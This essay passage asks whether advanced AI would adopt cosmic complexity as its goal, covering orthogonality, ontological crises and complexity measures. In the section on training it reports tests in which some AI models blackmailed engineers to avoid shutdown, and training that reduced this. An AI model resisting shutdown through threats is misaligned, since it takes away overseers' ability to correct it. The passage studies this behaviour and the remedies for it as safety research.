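An AI that studied cosmic history might decide that complexity is good and act on that. Smart argues for something close to this in *The Goodness of the Universe*. He believes that networks of people and machines become more ethical and empathic as they grow more complex, and that postbiological minds will be kinder than biological life could ever be. He relies mainly on histories of human behaviour, such as Steven Pinker's account of declining violence and Norbert Elias's study of European manners from 800 to 1900. Smart admits that there is "little science today to prove or disprove such beliefs".

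One reader of the essay objected that cruelty may only have changed its form, for example into inequality, and that a climate disaster could undo any progress. The reader added that Western civilisation took more than a thousand years to recover from the fall of Rome. Smart replied that Rome's fall mostly ended one set of organisations and did little to set back the wider network, though he accepted that progress has been less smooth than Pinker described. But if the fall of Rome hardly counts against his view, it is hard to say what would. Germany was no kinder in 1940 than in 1840, though it had far more kinds of machines, trades and institutions.

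Even if Smart is right, he has not shown that AIs will aim at complexity. He thinks complex minds will be good, and a good mind would presumably care about other people. It might have no more interest in complexity for its own sake than most kind people do.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel comes closer to valuing complexity itself. In *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010) he names joy, growth and choice as three basic values, and by growth he means roughly the creation of new patterns. An AI that accepted all three would promote new patterns only as far as this was compatible with joy and choice.

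Bostrom's orthogonality thesis explains why a clever AI need not adopt any goal drawn from the cosmic trend. An AI that predicts and plans well could learn that complexity has risen for 13.8 billion years, just as it learns the height of a mountain, and use both facts to pursue the goals it already had. An AI whose goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay might use the trend to predict how many hotels will be built on the beach.

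Some philosophers think that there are moral truths and that a fully rational being would be motivated by them. Bostrom's thesis is compatible with this view because it concerns intelligence only in his narrow sense. An AI could be superb at planning but lack whatever allows moral truths to motivate people. Even if an AI were motivated by moral truths, it would follow that it valued complexity only if one of those truths were that complexity is good. Understanding a trend also doesn't automatically lead people to adopt it as a goal. Evolutionary biologists know what selection favoured, for example, but we don't expect them to have the largest families.

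Heylighen argues that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models, because they learn facts and values together from the same human texts. A model asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production might propose new materials or better machines, but it would not suggest feeding people into the factory, because almost nothing that people write would make that a plausible next step. The thesis is about which minds are possible, however, and this argument shows at most that one way of building AI tends to produce certain combinations of knowledge and values. But if Heylighen is right, the goal claim is harder to defend, because a language model would pick up the values of the people whose writing it learned from, and few of them want complexity for its own sake. The model may have been trained on Smart and Goertzel, but it has also been trained on T. H. Huxley and a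 great deal of writing about unrelated subjects.

### How training shapes present models

Human writing also contains many stories about treacherous machines. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published tests that put AIs from several companies in fictional dilemmas. Some of the AIs blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that Claude did this mainly because its safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats and had not covered such situations, so it fell back on what it had learned from text about how AIs behave. It also misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

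Kutasov and colleagues then tried several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4, which initially misbehaved in 22 per cent of their test cases. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and with nearly three times as much text it fell to about 1 per cent. Examples in which the AI advised people about their own ethical dilemmas achieved the same result with a twenty-eighth of the text. The model trained on this advice also did better in a broader audit of its behaviour, whereas direct training on cases like the test had not reduced misbehaviour in separate audits.

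Versions of the same model, with the same architecture and cosmic history, behaved very differently because engineers had trained them on different text.

Training does not always work this well. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Newer models can also solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it harder to see what they are trying to do. So it is hard to be sure of a current model's goals, but neither study found a drift towards complexity.

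### When a goal no longer fits the world

An AI's goal refers to things in the world as the AI understands them, and its understanding may change. Suppose engineers tell a machine to keep a room at a certain temperature, and define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the machine replaces its classical physics with quantum physics, its new model may contain no distinct atoms at all. The result is what de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls an ontological crisis. (An agent's ontology is its model of what exists.)

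A supporter of the goal claim could argue that an AI in this position would look for a target that makes sense in any model of the world, and that complexity is a natural choice. The physicist Max Tegmark raised a related worry in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence: The Physics Challenge* (2014). He argued that if everything is an arrangement of particles, people will need to say rigorously how the particles ought to be arranged, and that if they fail, the future is unlikely to contain humans.

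De Blanc suggests that the AI keep its old goal and translate it to fit its new model. The AI looks for the best match between the states of the new model and those of the old one, so that each model can predict what the other would. It then values each new state as much as the old states that match it.

In his example, an agent thinks it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. A computer search matched the ends of the new corridor with the ends of the old one, and matched the new middle square about equally with the two old inner squares. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right-hand end. If it had wanted the third of the four squares, the same match would give full value to the fourth of the five squares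 and about half value to the middle one.

De Blanc calls this method ad hoc, and it works only for simple models with a limited number of states. His search also found several different solutions, and he reports the best of ten attempts. An AI with a more realistic model of the world might translate its goal badly, but the result would be a distorted version of the old goal. There is no particular reason why the distortion should turn a goal about paperclips into one about complexity.

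Someone who loses a religious faith may go through a similar crisis, finding that their main goal, to please God, no longer refers to anything. Most such people carry on with other things they already cared about, such as their families or their work. An AI with only one goal would have nothing to fall back on. Losing that goal would not create a desire for another, so the AI might stop.

If it did turn to complexity, it would have to choose a measure, and the measures lead to very different futures:

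| Measure | What an AI might build to maximise it |
|---|---|
| Energy rate density (Φm) | Engines, since a Boeing 747 scores 180 times as high as a human brain |
| Length of the shortest exact description | Random noise, which has no short description |
| Apparent complexity | Swirls like those of cream in coffee, at whatever scale the blur preserves |
| Number of different kinds of part | Endless one-off objects, useful or not |
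| Functional information | Whatever does the chosen job best |

Functional information cannot guide an AI until somebody chooses the function. If the function is making paperclips, an AI that maximises functional information will look for the best possible paperclip factory, a goal close to that of Bostrom's paperclip-making AI. If the function is persistence, it might build something extremely durable, like a very large diamond.

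An AI that adopted complexity as its goal to escape one ontological crisis could soon face another. To count the parts of a system, it needs a model of what those parts are, and a new model may identify different parts.

### Whether people would survive

An AI that maximised complexity might not keep humans safe, even though we are among the most complex things known, because the outcome depends on how complexity is measured. A 747 has more than a thousand times the Φm of a human body, so an AI that maximised Φm would do better to burn our food in engines than to leave it for us to eat.

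An AI that valued information might keep records of people without keeping the people alive. Human genomes are so alike that software can store one person's in about 4 megabytes, as a list of differences from a reference genome. At that rate, the genomes of everyone alive would take up about 33 petabytes, which would easily fit in one large data centre.

Measuring complexity by the number of different parts counts some harms as increases, though it seems more favourable to people because they differ from one another and make varied things. A tumour often contains many kinds of abnormal cell, so removing it makes the patient less complex in this sense. A new disease adds variety, and so do the deformities it causes.

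Even if living people scored well on complexity, an AI that wanted as much complexity as possible would let them survive only if nothing else it could make from the same resources scored higher. The energy that one person uses could run six of the 20-watt machine minds that Sutton hopes to build.

The underlying problem is Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. Heylighen gives the example of universities that judge scientists by how many papers they publish, and so encourage them to split their work into many small, weak papers. Complexity is a similarly imperfect measure of human welfare. Many good things, such as friendships, cities and rainforests, are complex, so more complexity often comes with a richer life. But a powerful AI that pursued only complexity would soon find ways to increase it without improving people's lives.

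People would be much safer with an AI that valued complexity as one thing among many. Such an AI might protect endangered languages and species that a more single-minded machine would sacrifice for efficiency. But people's safety would then depend on the AI's other values, above all its concern for them, and its makers would have to train it to have those values.
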